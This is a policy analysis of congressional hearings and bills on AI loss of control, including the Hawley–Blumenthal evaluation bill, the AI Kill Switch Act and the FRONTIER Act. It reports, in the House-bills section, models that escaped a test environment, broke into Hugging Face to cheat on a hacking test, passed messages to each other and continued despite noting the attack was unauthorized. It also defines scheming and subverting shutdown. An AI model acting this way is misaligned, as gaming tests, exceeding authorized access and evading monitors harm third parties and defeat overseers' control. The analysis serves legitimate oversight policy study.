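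Then Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, said he knew AI wasn't going away and asked whether anyone on the panel believed that in this AI race "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction".

Robert Atkinson, founder of the technology think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), was one of the most optimistic people at the hearing. His prepared points, in ITIF's *Comments to House Oversight Regarding AI and American Power* (2026), began with productivity and how faster growth could shrink the deficit. He didn't think AI was going to kill everyone, but in answer to Crane's question he said the government should "seriously fund" AI safety research, because people needed to know much more about how the models work.

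Crane's question about loss of control was better than most at the June 2025 hearing because he asked about the race itself rather than who would win it. But he didn't say how the destruction might happen, and he could have been thinking of AI-enabled war. Many of the lawmakers were also worried about Anthropic's new Mythos model, which the company had limited to selected customers because of its hacking ability. That news may have prompted the question more than anything advocates had said about China.

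The other Republicans had different concerns. Timmons asked whether it should be illegal for AI to make pornography using a real person's likeness. John McGuire of Virginia worried that a model might refuse to let American forces take lethal action because it judged the action immoral. Such a refusal would arguably be a loss of control, but McGuire was worried about too much moral restraint. Burlison wanted to know how congressional districts could attract AI companies.

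### How encouraged should advocates have been?

Some people who follow AI policy were delighted with the June 2025 hearing. Peter Wildeford, who later joined Beall's organization, called it "the most AGI-serious Congressional discussion in history", as quoted by Mowshowitz. He thought Dunn's reply to Clark was perfect and that Moran had identified what makes modern AI fundamentally different. *Washington is waking up to AGI*, from Transformer's weekly newsletter, described a level of awareness that "would have been unthinkable just months ago". A forum post, *You should update on how DC is talking about AI* (2025), argued that policymakers now knew AI was a big deal and that advocates should move on to telling them what to do about it.

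They had a point. Loss of control came up at the September 2023 Senate hearing mainly because a Democrat raised it. This time two Republicans raised it at a hearing about China, and one of them did not accept an AI executive's reassurances. Republican chairmen also invited Beall to both the 2025 hearing and the 2026 roundtable, which is some evidence that a former Pentagon official with a security argument could get invitations that other advocates might not.

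But the optimists described the hearing generously. Transformer quoted Johnson's remark that the testimony had scared members but left out his next remark, that America had to win. The forum post praised Moran for explaining how dangerous it would be to let China achieve automated AI research, which is a fair account of his question but makes it mostly a point about China. Mowshowitz, who watched the whole hearing, was less impressed. He said "It's a start" about the better parts, but thought most of the talk was "orchestrated rhetoric" about democracy and authoritarianism.

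That same week, as Transformer acknowledged, Congress seemed ready to block state regulation of AI for ten years. Fox Business presented the hearing differently to its conservative audience. Its article *Lawmakers grapple with questions of safety vs speed in AI race* reported that lawmakers of both parties were "adamant" that the United States must lead.

A later survey, *What Washington Says About AGI*, found that few members of Congress had publicly taken AGI seriously, and that those who had weren't concentrated in either party. The survey used one AI model to research every member's statements and another to score them. Its author admits building much of it casually, so the individual scores deserve little trust. But the general finding fits a hearing where two members from each party raised loss of control.

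Republicans at these events mostly showed curiosity. Moran went a little further by agreeing with Beall, but no Republican asked Beall about his proposed program to test for loss of control, even though it would be classified and run by the government, which should suit a defense hawk about as well as any such program could. Their silence suggests that the security framing made them more comfortable listening to Beall without making them share his main worry. It doesn't prove indifference, because members of a committee on China get five minutes each and will naturally spend them on China.

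The witnesses made it easier for Republican members to keep the focus on China. Clark answered a question about Claude by recommending a closer look at Chinese models. When Hinson accused China of "weaponizing" American innovation, Beall thanked her for using that word instead of "misuse", because he wanted people to understand the stakes. The word is stronger, but it implies that someone controls the AI, and Beall had come to warn the committee about AI that nobody could control.

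## What would the Hawley–Blumenthal risk evaluation bill do about loss of control?

On September 29, 2025, three months after Beall asked Congress for a classified program to test AI for loss of control, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill to create a very similar program. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938, would have the Department of Energy test the most powerful models for loss of control and several other dangers, report the results to developers and advise Congress. But the department could not stop a company from releasing a model that did badly in the tests.

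### What a developer would have to do

The U.S. Senate text covers AI systems trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, the same threshold as in Romney's bill. The energy secretary would have 90 days to set up the program. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over whatever the program needed, which might include a model's code, training data and weights. A developer that refused could not release its model, even as open source, and would be liable for a fine of at least $1 million a day. The text sets no maximum fine, whereas Romney's bill capped fines at $1 million a day.

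The ban on release depends only on whether the developer cooperates. The bill contains no criteria that a model must pass and no approval step, but some of the coverage missed this. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* said a model would first have to meet required safety criteria. *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI*, in the libertarian magazine Reason, said developers would submit their models for "testing and approval".

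In the earlier example, a company's supply agent lies about its work but won't help anyone build a bomb. Romney's bill gave the government no power to require a test for the lying. Under Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, the department would look for the lying, describe it in a formal report to the company and recommend ways to contain it, but the company could still sell the agent.

A hostile secretary might still be able to hold up a release. Romney's bill gave reviewers 90 days, but this one sets no deadline for finishing the tests and doesn't define how much participation is enough. The department could keep asking for more data, and a company that stopped answering would risk the ban and the fines. Reason quotes Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, who calls the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI". The text doesn't create a veto, but Ball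 may well be right that officials could use it as one. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), from a blog that follows security legislation, makes the same point more carefully. It says the department would get no formal power to regulate, but the demands for information and the penalty would amount to "a de facto regulatory scheme".

The bill covers more of a system's development than Romney's did. Its definition of a developer includes anyone who takes steps to start a training run of an advanced system, so the duty to cooperate could begin well before release. But the bill also defines an advanced system as one whose training has already passed the threshold, so a company could argue that it had no duty to the department until the run was nearly over. As in Romney's bill, the ban itself wouldn't cover a model that a company used only internally.

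The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, shows the bill's limits. The attack grew out of a test at OpenAI. According to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, Hawley called the company's conduct "reckless" and sent its chief executive, Sam Altman, 16 questions about it. Under S. 2938, the Energy Department could have demanded technical details of the model if it was large enough for the bill to cover. But the bill doesn't require companies to report incidents, so officials would first have had to find out about the attack. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* pointed out this gap when the bill came out, citing Daniel Ho of Stanford, who wants governments to pair testing before release with reports of what goes wrong afterward.

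### Seven ways to lose control

The bill asks the department to measure how likely each model is to be involved in an "adverse AI incident". A loss-of-control scenario is the first kind of incident listed, and a system needs to meet only one of seven conditions. Most of them also fit fairly trivial behavior:

| Condition | A harmless case that would meet it |
|---|---|
| Acts contrary to its instructions or programming | A chatbot writes 300 words when the user asked for 200 |
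| Departs from its designers' or operators' rules | A store's chatbot mentions a discount that the store wanted kept quiet |
| Changes its operating rules or safety limits without permission | A coding agent edits its own settings file to finish a job |
| Operates beyond its intended scope | A math tutor gives someone a soup recipe |
| Pursues goals its designers or operators did not intend | The agent that went to the coin's old location |
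| Subverts oversight or shutdown | An agent turns off a log that is filling up the disk |
| Otherwise acts unpredictably "so as to be harmful to humanity" | None |

The first condition is the broadest. Every chatbot sometimes fails to follow instructions, and some failures, such as writing too long a summary, are too minor to involve the Energy Department.

The drafters joined the seven conditions with "or" and mentioned harm only in the last, so the other six seem to apply whether or not the behavior harms humanity. A lawyer could argue that the word "otherwise" in the last condition limits all seven to behavior that harms humanity. Such a limit would be sensible, but reading it into this bill is a strain.

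They also treated "designers or operators" as though the two always wanted the same thing. Suppose a developer trains a model never to recommend drug doses, and a clinic that uses the model tells it to recommend them. The model must either act contrary to its operator's instruction or break its designer's rule, and either one is a loss-of-control scenario under the bill.

For now, this loose definition would do limited damage, because the bill attaches no penalty to an incident. It would mainly make the tests less useful. Any model is almost certain to disobey an instruction at some point, and Congress would learn nothing from a report that put the likelihood near 100 percent for every model. The department could fix this by grading incidents according to severity, as Stix and colleagues do, though the bill doesn't require it to. A broad definition also has an advantage, because small failures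 can be early warnings. An agent that edits its settings to finish a harmless job may later edit a security setting for the same reason.

The definition would become dangerous if a later Congress reused it in a law with real powers. Read literally, a rule against releasing any model capable of a "loss-of-control scenario" would ban every model.

### Scheming and superintelligence

The definition of "scheming behavior" is better because it covers only behavior aimed at deceiving designers or operators, which excludes ordinary errors such as a chatbot getting a date wrong. The bill also counts attempts, which is important because every attempt should fail in a well-run test.

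The bill defines "artificial superintelligence" as AI that can work by itself for long periods toward broad goals, can match or exceed people at most mental tasks, and may be able to change itself in ways that could plausibly escape human control. An AI that could easily be modified to meet all three conditions also counts.

The bill sets a lower bar for the ability of a "superintelligence" than most people do, because a system would only have to match human ability, not far exceed it. But the definition also includes the danger, so a highly capable machine that could never escape control wouldn't qualify. The words "potentially" and "plausibly" would give the secretary a lot of discretion.

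If superintelligence seems likely to arise, the department must draw up options for preventing or managing it, "including potential nationalization". Reason magazine found this ominous. Congress would have to pass another law before anyone could seize a company, but it is still remarkable that a Republican senator sponsored a bill that would require officials to consider nationalization. Nationalization would take decisions away from companies that Hawley distrusts, and it might end a race among American labs, but it wouldn't make an AI that its makers can't control any easier to control.

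The bill would mostly produce advice of this kind. Within 360 days of enactment, the secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, based on the program's results. Setting up the program could take 90 of those days, so the department might have only about nine months of test results. In the plan, the secretary would recommend standards and licensing rules, propose ways to monitor AI hardware and cloud computing, and say whether oversight required a new agency or more money. The secretary would also have to discuss self-replication and AI that does AI research, evaluate the risk to human existence, and update the plan every year. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

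### A threshold that models have slipped under

When the senators introduced the bill, Biometric Update described the 10^26 threshold as a high bar meant to catch only frontier models. It also warned that better algorithms could let dangerous systems stay below the threshold.

Fourteen months later, this had happened at Anthropic, one of the leading companies. Its chief science officer reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that it had used less than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Those totals seem complete, since the company said they include reinforcement learning and the other training that follows the first stage, as *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) noted on the forum LessWrong. If the bill had been law, Anthropic could have released most of its 2026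 models without telling the Energy Department anything.

The threshold may still catch the very best models. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's strongest lines, Mythos and Fable, to have used more. But he also offered some rough numbers that show how quickly this could change. Suppose Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations, and suppose the training methods that arrived in 2026 are three times as efficient. A developer could then build an equally capable model with

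(3 × 10^26) / 3 = 10^26 operations.

The bill covers only systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, so the new model would be exempt. Both of Nesov's inputs are guesses, but if he is roughly right, the bill would regulate the first company to reach a new level of ability and exempt those that reach it later with less compute.

The bill allows for a new definition, which the secretary would write as a rule and send to Congress. The rule would take effect only after a joint resolution approving it became law. That would be slow for a field in which companies release new models every few months, because a joint resolution goes through nearly the same steps as a bill and S. 2938 sets no faster procedure for this one.

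Computing power has no obvious replacement as a measure. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that labs pace themselves by pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a member of the testing organization METR who thought this much better than compute alone, because so much progress now comes from efficiency. Kaplan replied that the measure doesn't capture reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. A law based on pretraining loss could therefore miss some of the skills an AI would need to escape control.

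The simplest fix would be to let the department adjust the threshold on its own. But officials would then decide which companies the law covered, and many Republicans would hate that.

### Is it a security bill?

The bill has some features of a security law. The Energy Department, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, would do classified testing with attackers as skilled as "sophisticated malicious actors", and weaponization by a foreign adversary is second in the bill's list of incidents. But the text never names China, and it uses the phrase "national security" only once, in a sentence that also mentions civil liberties and labor markets. It uses "humanity" four times, always as something in danger.

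Hawley's public case had even less to do with security. *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), from Hawley's office, quotes him as saying that the risks of Big Tech's AI were growing "unchecked and underreported". In a post on X that Reason quotes, he talked about American jobs. Blumenthal mentioned threats to infrastructure, labor markets and civil liberties in his statement, and accused AI companies of rushing unsafe products to market. Neither man's statement mentioned AI escaping control. The bill did, as did a memo about it that Axios obtained. The memo gave loss of control and weaponization by adversaries as its two examples of what the program would study.

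The Hawley–Blumenthal bill is partly a security bill, but its sponsors promoted it mostly on other grounds. This counts somewhat against the theory that Republicans need to hear about loss of control in the language of defense. Romney used much more of that language, yet his bill left out loss of control. Hawley put loss of control first in his list of dangers, but appealed more to distrust of the companies and fear for people's jobs. Two senators are a small sample, but their bills don't suggest that using security language leads senators to address loss of control.

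A year later, after AI agents had broken into real systems, the sponsors did argue that AI acting by itself was a security threat. They wrote to congressional leaders that the incidents had "removed lingering doubts" about whether such agents could "wreak havoc on our cyber infrastructure", according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

### The case against it

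Reason mainly objects that companies would spend time and money "bubble-wrapping" their products that they could have spent on keeping America dominant in AI. It also considers Hawley's fear for jobs overblown. The libertarian magazine thus defended the companies partly by appealing to national rivalry. How much the bill would slow companies down depends on how long the tests take, which the text doesn't specify. A few weeks of testing for a handful of models each year would be a very small burden on the industry, but an open-ended wait could be a heavy one.

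The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, raised a more troubling objection, on security grounds, to a discussion draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, that contains the same testing program. The think tank's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026) argues that making companies give their weights to the government would create a new target for spies. The Energy Department has a poor security record. Intruders got into its systems 159 times between 2010 and 2014, Russian intelligence breached its business networks in 2020, and in July 2025 foreign hackers broke into a Kansas City plant that makes most of the non-nuclear parts of American nuclear weapons.

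A program meant to keep AI out of the wrong hands shouldn't make it easier to steal. The bill allows the department to ask for a model's weights when it needs them but doesn't require it to, so a careful secretary could leave them on the company's own computers and run the tests there. Congress could resolve most of the concern about theft by adding a sentence or two to require this.

The foundation also asks why the department should duplicate CAISI, which already tests models through voluntary agreements with the companies, and it complains that the program comes with no new money. The funding complaint is hard to answer, because the department would have to hire experts, run classified tests and design a national oversight system out of its existing budget. Romney's bill, by contrast, authorized $50 million for its office.

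The sponsors have mostly replied that they aren't asking for much. The description of the bill that Axios received contrasted "common-sense government oversight" with proposals to leave the companies alone. In Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* (2026), Hawley called the bill "pretty modest". That September he told Roll Call that the administration was already doing some of this testing informally and he wanted to "put a little more process around it" so the testing would continue.

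This is a fair answer to Republicans who think the government shouldn't test models at all, since Trump's own administration was already doing some testing. It doesn't address concerns about delay or the safety of the weights. "Modest" is an odd word for a bill that mentions nationalization, although it fits what the department could actually do to a company.

### Fourteen months in committee

Blumenthal was the only cosponsor for nearly six months, until Blackburn joined him on March 19, 2026, according to the legislative tracker PolicyRisk. She sits on the Commerce Committee, which has the bill, and chairs a subcommittee. Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026) said this might be enough to get the bill considered, unless the AI industry's opposition stopped it. But as of June, Blackburn was still the only one of the committee's 28 members to have cosponsored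 the bill, and Legisletter's *S. 2938* recorded no action since the day it was introduced.

Blackburn had meanwhile put the program in another draft bill. The Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section* lists it as the sixth of seventeen titles, in a draft that also covers children's safety, copyright and bias against conservatives. Daniel Colson of the AI Policy Network makes the security argument in the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn Announces Growing Momentum for TRUMP AMERICA AI Act* (2026). He praises the Energy Department testing, names loss of control and weaponization, and says the legislation "extends our competitive advantage". Most of the other supporters quoted there talk about children or copyright, so Blackburn's interest in the draft is weak evidence of her view of runaway AI.

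In a September 2026 letter, Hawley and Blumenthal asked for a vote on S. 2938. "Industry-led evaluations are not enough," they wrote. Solender reported that the letter came within a week or so of public warnings from current and former Anthropic and OpenAI employees about the existential risks of their own products. The timing was poor because President Trump was calling the danger a hoax and Congress was about to leave for a long recess before the midterm elections.

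Senate Majority Leader John Thune told reporters that he was working on separate AI legislation with Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar and thought it was the "right approach", according to Roll Call. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee and decides whether S. 2938 gets a markup, was helping Thune. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, did not think any AI proposal was ready for a vote.

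On September 30, Hawley held a subcommittee hearing on attacks by rogue AI agents. Roll Call reported that Blumenthal urged support for S. 2938 there. Hawley talked more about a separate bill he planned, which would make companies liable for what their agents do. A witness, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, asked for mandatory evaluations while a company is developing a model and using it internally. S. 2938 doesn't clearly provide for these.

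By early December 2026, about a month before the bill was due to expire, there was no public sign that the Commerce Committee had taken it up.

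## What do the House bills of 2026 say about loss of control?

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. Two days later, House members introduced two bills that name loss of control, both with Republican support. The members had started work on both bills before anyone outside the companies knew of the hack, but the hack gave them a much better argument for acting quickly.

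OpenAI's models were taking a test of hacking ability, with some of their usual safeguards switched off, in an environment meant to keep them offline. They got online anyway, worked out that Hugging Face might have the answers, and broke in to look for them. *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) reported that they did this to cheat on the test.

OpenAI (2026) first called this "an unprecedented cyber incident". Its fuller account of August 26, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), attributes the incident mostly to an internal research model that the company never planned to release, and to a lesser extent to GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of the agents noted in their written reasoning that attacking another company was probably unauthorized, then carried on. OpenAI described their actions as misaligned and the incident as a "warning shot".

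This is better evidence than most laboratory studies of scheming because OpenAI wasn't trying to make its models misbehave, although it had told them to hack and weakened their safeguards. The incident was probably a "deviation" on the scale that Stix and colleagues proposed, since people stopped it and the known damage fell far short of a national emergency. Anthropic and Meta said in the following weeks that their own models had also hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

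### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced H.R. 9917, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), on July 23 with Nathaniel Moran, the Texas Republican who had agreed with Beall at the June 2025 hearing. The bill would require the largest AI companies to be able to shut down their own systems and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so.

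The bill covers systems whose developers used more than $100 million of computing power, at cloud prices. The company must also offer the technology to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Personal, academic and noncommercial uses are exempt. A rich laboratory that had never sold anything would therefore not be covered, however dangerous its models were. The department would have to update these definitions every year, so it could change them to cover such laboratories without a new act of Congress. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill doesn't allow its threshold to be changed that way.

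In a "loss-of-control scenario", an AI system pursues "a goal that is not a goal intended by the developer or operator". The bill gives four examples:

- disobeying instructions in a context involving critical infrastructure or other high stakes
- changing operating rules or safety restrictions without permission
- subverting a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- getting unauthorized access to its own weights

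Much of this resembles Hawley and Blumenthal's list, but Lieu and Moran's version is tighter. Its example of disobeying instructions is limited to high-stakes contexts, which leaves out a chatbot that writes 300 words instead of 200. The definition is still loose in one respect, because its four examples aren't exhaustive and a system pursuing some trivial unintended goal could qualify.

A company would have to report four kinds of "covered incidents" within 15 days of learning about them. Three count even if no harm results: a loss-of-control scenario, a system interfering with a lawful shutdown instruction, and a system hiding its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism. The fourth is unintended conduct by a system that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million in economic damage.

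The Secretary of Homeland Security would decide whether a covered incident had occurred, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. If one had, the Secretary could order the company to act, for example by cutting off some users or shutting down the whole system. The order would have to be proportionate to the incident. The company would also have to preserve the model's weights and records, warn users where practicable, and confirm that it had obeyed. The department would then have to verify this.

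The supply agent that lies about its work could have reached the market under either Senate bill. Under the Kill Switch Act, Homeland Security could order the company to restrict the agent or switch it off if it hid its actions from a monitoring system after customers had started using it. But this bill doesn't require testing, so officials would depend on the company to notice the lying and tell them.

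A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider an order, and would have to obey it in the meantime. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would be denied. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. Ordinary violations of the Act would cost up to $2 million a day, and defying an emergency order up to $20 million a day. At the higher rate, the smallest company that the bill covers would lose its entire $500 million in qualifying revenue in 25 days. The largest companies could afford to defy an order for much longer, although the Attorney General could also go to court to make them comply.

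This is a real power to stop a model, which Hawley and Blumenthal's bill lacks. But the secretary must first determine that an incident "has occurred", so a frightening test result isn't enough. An order to a company also does little about copies of a model that have already left its computers, a limit that matters most for the escaped superintelligence that Beall fears. The bill does treat unauthorized access to the weights as loss of control, which might give officials a chance to act before a less capable model copies itself elsewhere.

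### Romney's bill in reverse

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) cites two recent incidents and says the bill "addresses the problems" that both caused. One is the OpenAI hack. In the other, the Commerce Department used an export law to make Anthropic shut down Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because they were so good at hacking.

The bill's text doesn't really cover the Anthropic case. A dangerous ability isn't a covered incident until the model uses it. If criminals used the model to cause $100 million in damage, that would probably count, because the developer hadn't intended it. But Homeland Security couldn't take a model off the market just because criminals might do that. Romney's bill let the government stop a release over hacking ability but didn't cover a model acting on its own. This bill covers a model acting on its own but largely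 leaves out hacking ability.

Brad Carson also made the bill sound broader than it is. In the announcement, he described a power to act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". The bill mentions credible risks only in telling the department what to consider when it writes rules about companies' shutdown systems. Steinhauser was more accurate when he said the government could order a shutdown "when a serious incident occurs".

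Moran welcomed further progress in AI and said that stewardship means making sure "humans keep the capability to control the technology we build". He made no security argument and mentioned neither China nor any other adversary, though a year earlier he had asked Beall and Clark what red line China must not cross. For many conservatives, stewardship is the religious idea of taking care of what God has entrusted to people. Moran didn't say whether he meant it that way, but stewardship makes the builders of AI responsible whether or not there is an enemy. The news report *House AI kill switch bill unveiled* interpreted his remarks as suggesting that the bill would help innovation.

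The security language in the announcement came from outside supporters. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, called the power to deactivate dangerous systems "a national security necessity". Connor Leahy of ControlAI, another advocacy group, spoke of AIs that "threaten national security" and of human extinction. Beall, who has done more than almost anyone to present loss of control as a security threat, talked mainly about business. He compared the bill to a car's brakes and said developers who could shut down their agents would "ship faster" and win customers. He probably thought House Republicans worried more about slowing down American companies than about whether escaped AI was a security problem.

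### Would it have covered the OpenAI hack?

The bill text on Lieu's website is dated July 13. The agents had already broken into Hugging Face by then, but Hugging Face didn't announce the intrusion until July 16, OpenAI's security staff didn't notice the agents' activity until July 19, and OpenAI's disclosure came on July 21. The hack therefore can't have influenced what the text covers, though it may have affected when Lieu and Moran introduced the bill and how they promoted it.

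This may explain why the definitions of a covered incident and a loss-of-control scenario both exclude anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". The exclusion is awkward because OpenAI's models were in the middle of a structured test.

A lawyer for OpenAI could argue that the whole incident was part of the test, since the agents attacked Hugging Face to get a better score. A government lawyer would reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that the models had left that environment. But the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't require to be in a controlled environment. The government's better argument is that nobody had structured an attack on Hugging Face. The exclusion presumably exists so that companies can safely provoke bad behavior and learn from it, and breaking into an unsuspecting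 company has nothing to do with that purpose.

OpenAI could also argue that the models were pursuing a goal it intended, though by means it didn't. In July it described them as "hyperfocused" on the test and going to extreme lengths for "a rather narrow testing goal". The August account makes this argument harder to maintain, because it describes agents taking up goals from one another and drifting away from their own tasks. Some had also got around restrictions on internet access, which resembles the bill's example of altering safety restrictions without permission.

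The bill probably would have covered the hack, but a cautious company's lawyers could in good faith have advised that it didn't. A shutdown order would have made little difference anyway. OpenAI began stopping the tests on July 19, before it had linked its agents to the attack, and later deactivated and encrypted the research model.

An earlier report might have helped much more. In late May, a team at OpenAI noticed agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. The people who handled a related security problem in early July didn't understand how significant this was. Much of the early misbehavior happened during training, which isn't obviously "structured testing", so the bill might have required a report on the warning signs more clearly than on the hack itself.

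Lieu and Moran could fix the exclusion by limiting it to behavior that stays inside the test environment. Moran already had a better version in another bill.

### The AI Incident Reporting Act

Moran introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act, H.R. 9477, on June 25, 2026, exactly a year after the China committee hearing and nearly four weeks before OpenAI's disclosure. LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) lists him as the bill's only sponsor. He was evidently worried about loss of control before the hack brought it wide attention.

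The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would require developers to report dangerous behavior and abilities shown by their AI models to the Commerce Department within seven days. The bill never uses the phrase "loss of control", but in substance it is a bill about loss of control. The first kind of behavior it lists includes evading human oversight, deceiving evaluators, resisting shutdown, and anything else that would "undermine the ability of human operators to reliably control the model".

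The list also covers stolen weights, help with cyberattacks, and help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. A company would have to report a model that, without prompting, could greatly speed up the development of more powerful AI, if the company reasonably believed this could have serious implications for security or public safety. This item closely matches the question about AI doing its own research that Moran asked at the hearing. Another item covers incidents that the company avoided only by luck.

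The Commerce Department would decide which models the bill covers, based mainly on what they can do. That should work better than a threshold based on computing power, because developers are now building capable models with less of it. The bill would cover only models that pose a significant risk to national security or public safety. Companies would have to report a covered model's attempts to escape control whether or not they threatened anybody, but would have to report on cyberattacks and weapons only when the risk was serious.

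The test exclusion in Moran's bill is much narrower than the one in the Kill Switch Act. A company could leave out bad behavior only if it arose solely from an evaluation designed to produce it, the model wasn't in normal use, and the behavior didn't indicate what the model would do in normal use. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, so it could have argued that the test was meant to produce unauthorized access. It would have had much more trouble arguing that the test was also meant to produce an attack on a real company or the secret messages between agents.

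The bill gives Commerce no power to stop a model. Commerce would have to tell congressional leaders and certain committee chairs within 48 hours about anything that posed an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm. A company that broke the law could face penalties of up to $2 million a day. Courts couldn't use a company's reports as evidence against it, and regulators couldn't use them to regulate or punish it, though agencies could still use them to respond to or prevent a danger. These protections might encourage companies to be frank, but a regulator who learned of reckless behavior from a report would have to prove it from other sources.

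As in July, Moran's own reasons had little to do with defense. The Office of Rep. Nathaniel Moran's *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act* quotes him as wanting AI to flourish, "but not without accountability and not without human oversight", and saying that the rule of law should apply to "this new frontier". Beall praised him as the leader of "a new vanguard of AI policy in the Republican Party". Beall named the dangers of AI launching a cyberattack and helping to build a biological weapon, but he didn't mention AI that resists shutdown, although the bill covers it. Steinhauser mentioned AI that evades human oversight, alongside attacks on the nation's infrastructure.

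### The Obernolte–Trahan bill

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote the most detailed of the House bills. They began with a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, released on June 4. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the draft was mainly about model safety and effects on workers. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) described it as the best chance yet for significant federal action, but reported opposition from industry, civil society and organized labor.

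On July 23, the same day as the Kill Switch Act, they introduced a shorter version called the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. It replaced the three-year ban on state laws about AI development with a narrower one that has no end date. A LessWrong post, *Congress moves at tech pace*, argues that the new bill showed seven weeks of real work and "wasn't a panic bill". That seems right, since a bill of more than 70 pages can't have been written in two days in reaction to a hack.

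The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require large developers to publish and follow a safety plan, called a frontier AI framework, and to hire outside auditors every year to check that they are following it. The largest developers would also need a licensed private organization to judge whether their precautions are good enough. Both the plan and that judgment would have to cover models a company uses only internally, which Romney's bill left out.

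The bill deals with loss of control in two places. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model might do this by helping with a weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

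"Loss of control" also appears in a list of "critical safety incidents", which developers would have to report to Commerce within 72 hours. The loss-of-control entry sets no minimum amount of damage. A separate entry covers scheming, without using the word, by listing a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring.

Obernolte and Trahan's bill never defines loss of control, so one company could adopt Bengio and colleagues' very demanding definition and report almost nothing, while a more nervous company could report every agent that disobeys. Hawley and Blumenthal's definition is too broad, but companies can at least consult it. Obernolte and Trahan could borrow the list in the Kill Switch Act, preferably without its exclusion for tests.

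Their standard for adequate precautions is also unusual. A developer must reduce the risk enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh it, taking account of both the probability and the size of each. Suppose an auditor expects a model to bring $200 billion in benefits, and thinks there is a 1 percent chance that it will escape control and do $5 trillion in damage. The expected loss is

0.01 × $5 trillion = $50 billion.

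The benefits are four times as large, so the model passes. Economists routinely compare costs and benefits this way, but few voters would accept a one-in-a-hundred chance of such a disaster. The method cannot be applied if the possible loss is human extinction, which has no agreed monetary value.

The compute threshold is a more practical weakness. The bill applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, has reported that most of the company's 2026 models fall below that. The bill would therefore already miss some very capable systems, and Commerce could only exclude more, because it may raise the threshold but not lower it.

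### Emergency orders, and who else could give them

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would need written findings and last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it by showing that the danger remained. The company could get an expedited hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order. Disobeying an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and doing so willfully could bring up to ten years in prison.

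Unlike Homeland Security under the Kill Switch Act, Commerce could act before anything had gone wrong, but only to prevent a very large disaster. The OpenAI hack would clearly have called for a report if it counted as loss of control. It would have justified an emergency order only if officials could foresee 50 casualties or $1 billion in property damage from what the agents might do next.

These orders would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model for posing an imminent catastrophic risk. Commerce could no longer use an export law for that purpose, as it did with Anthropic. The FRONTIER Act and the Kill Switch Act would also conflict if Congress passed both as written, because a company could challenge a shutdown order from Homeland Security whenever the department gave an imminent catastrophe as a substantial reason for it. Republicans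 who distrust official discretion might like having one procedure with firm time limits, though a department facing a real emergency might object to it.

According to LawAI, a legal research group, the June draft gave CAISI much of the work and $100 million a year. The July bill instead gives that work to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

The three bills differ most in how soon they would have required OpenAI to tell the government what was happening. The dates below would have applied if each bill had already been in force and had covered the models.

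| Bill | Agents get online without permission, late May | OpenAI links its agents to the hack, July 20 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Report due in early June | Report due July 27 |
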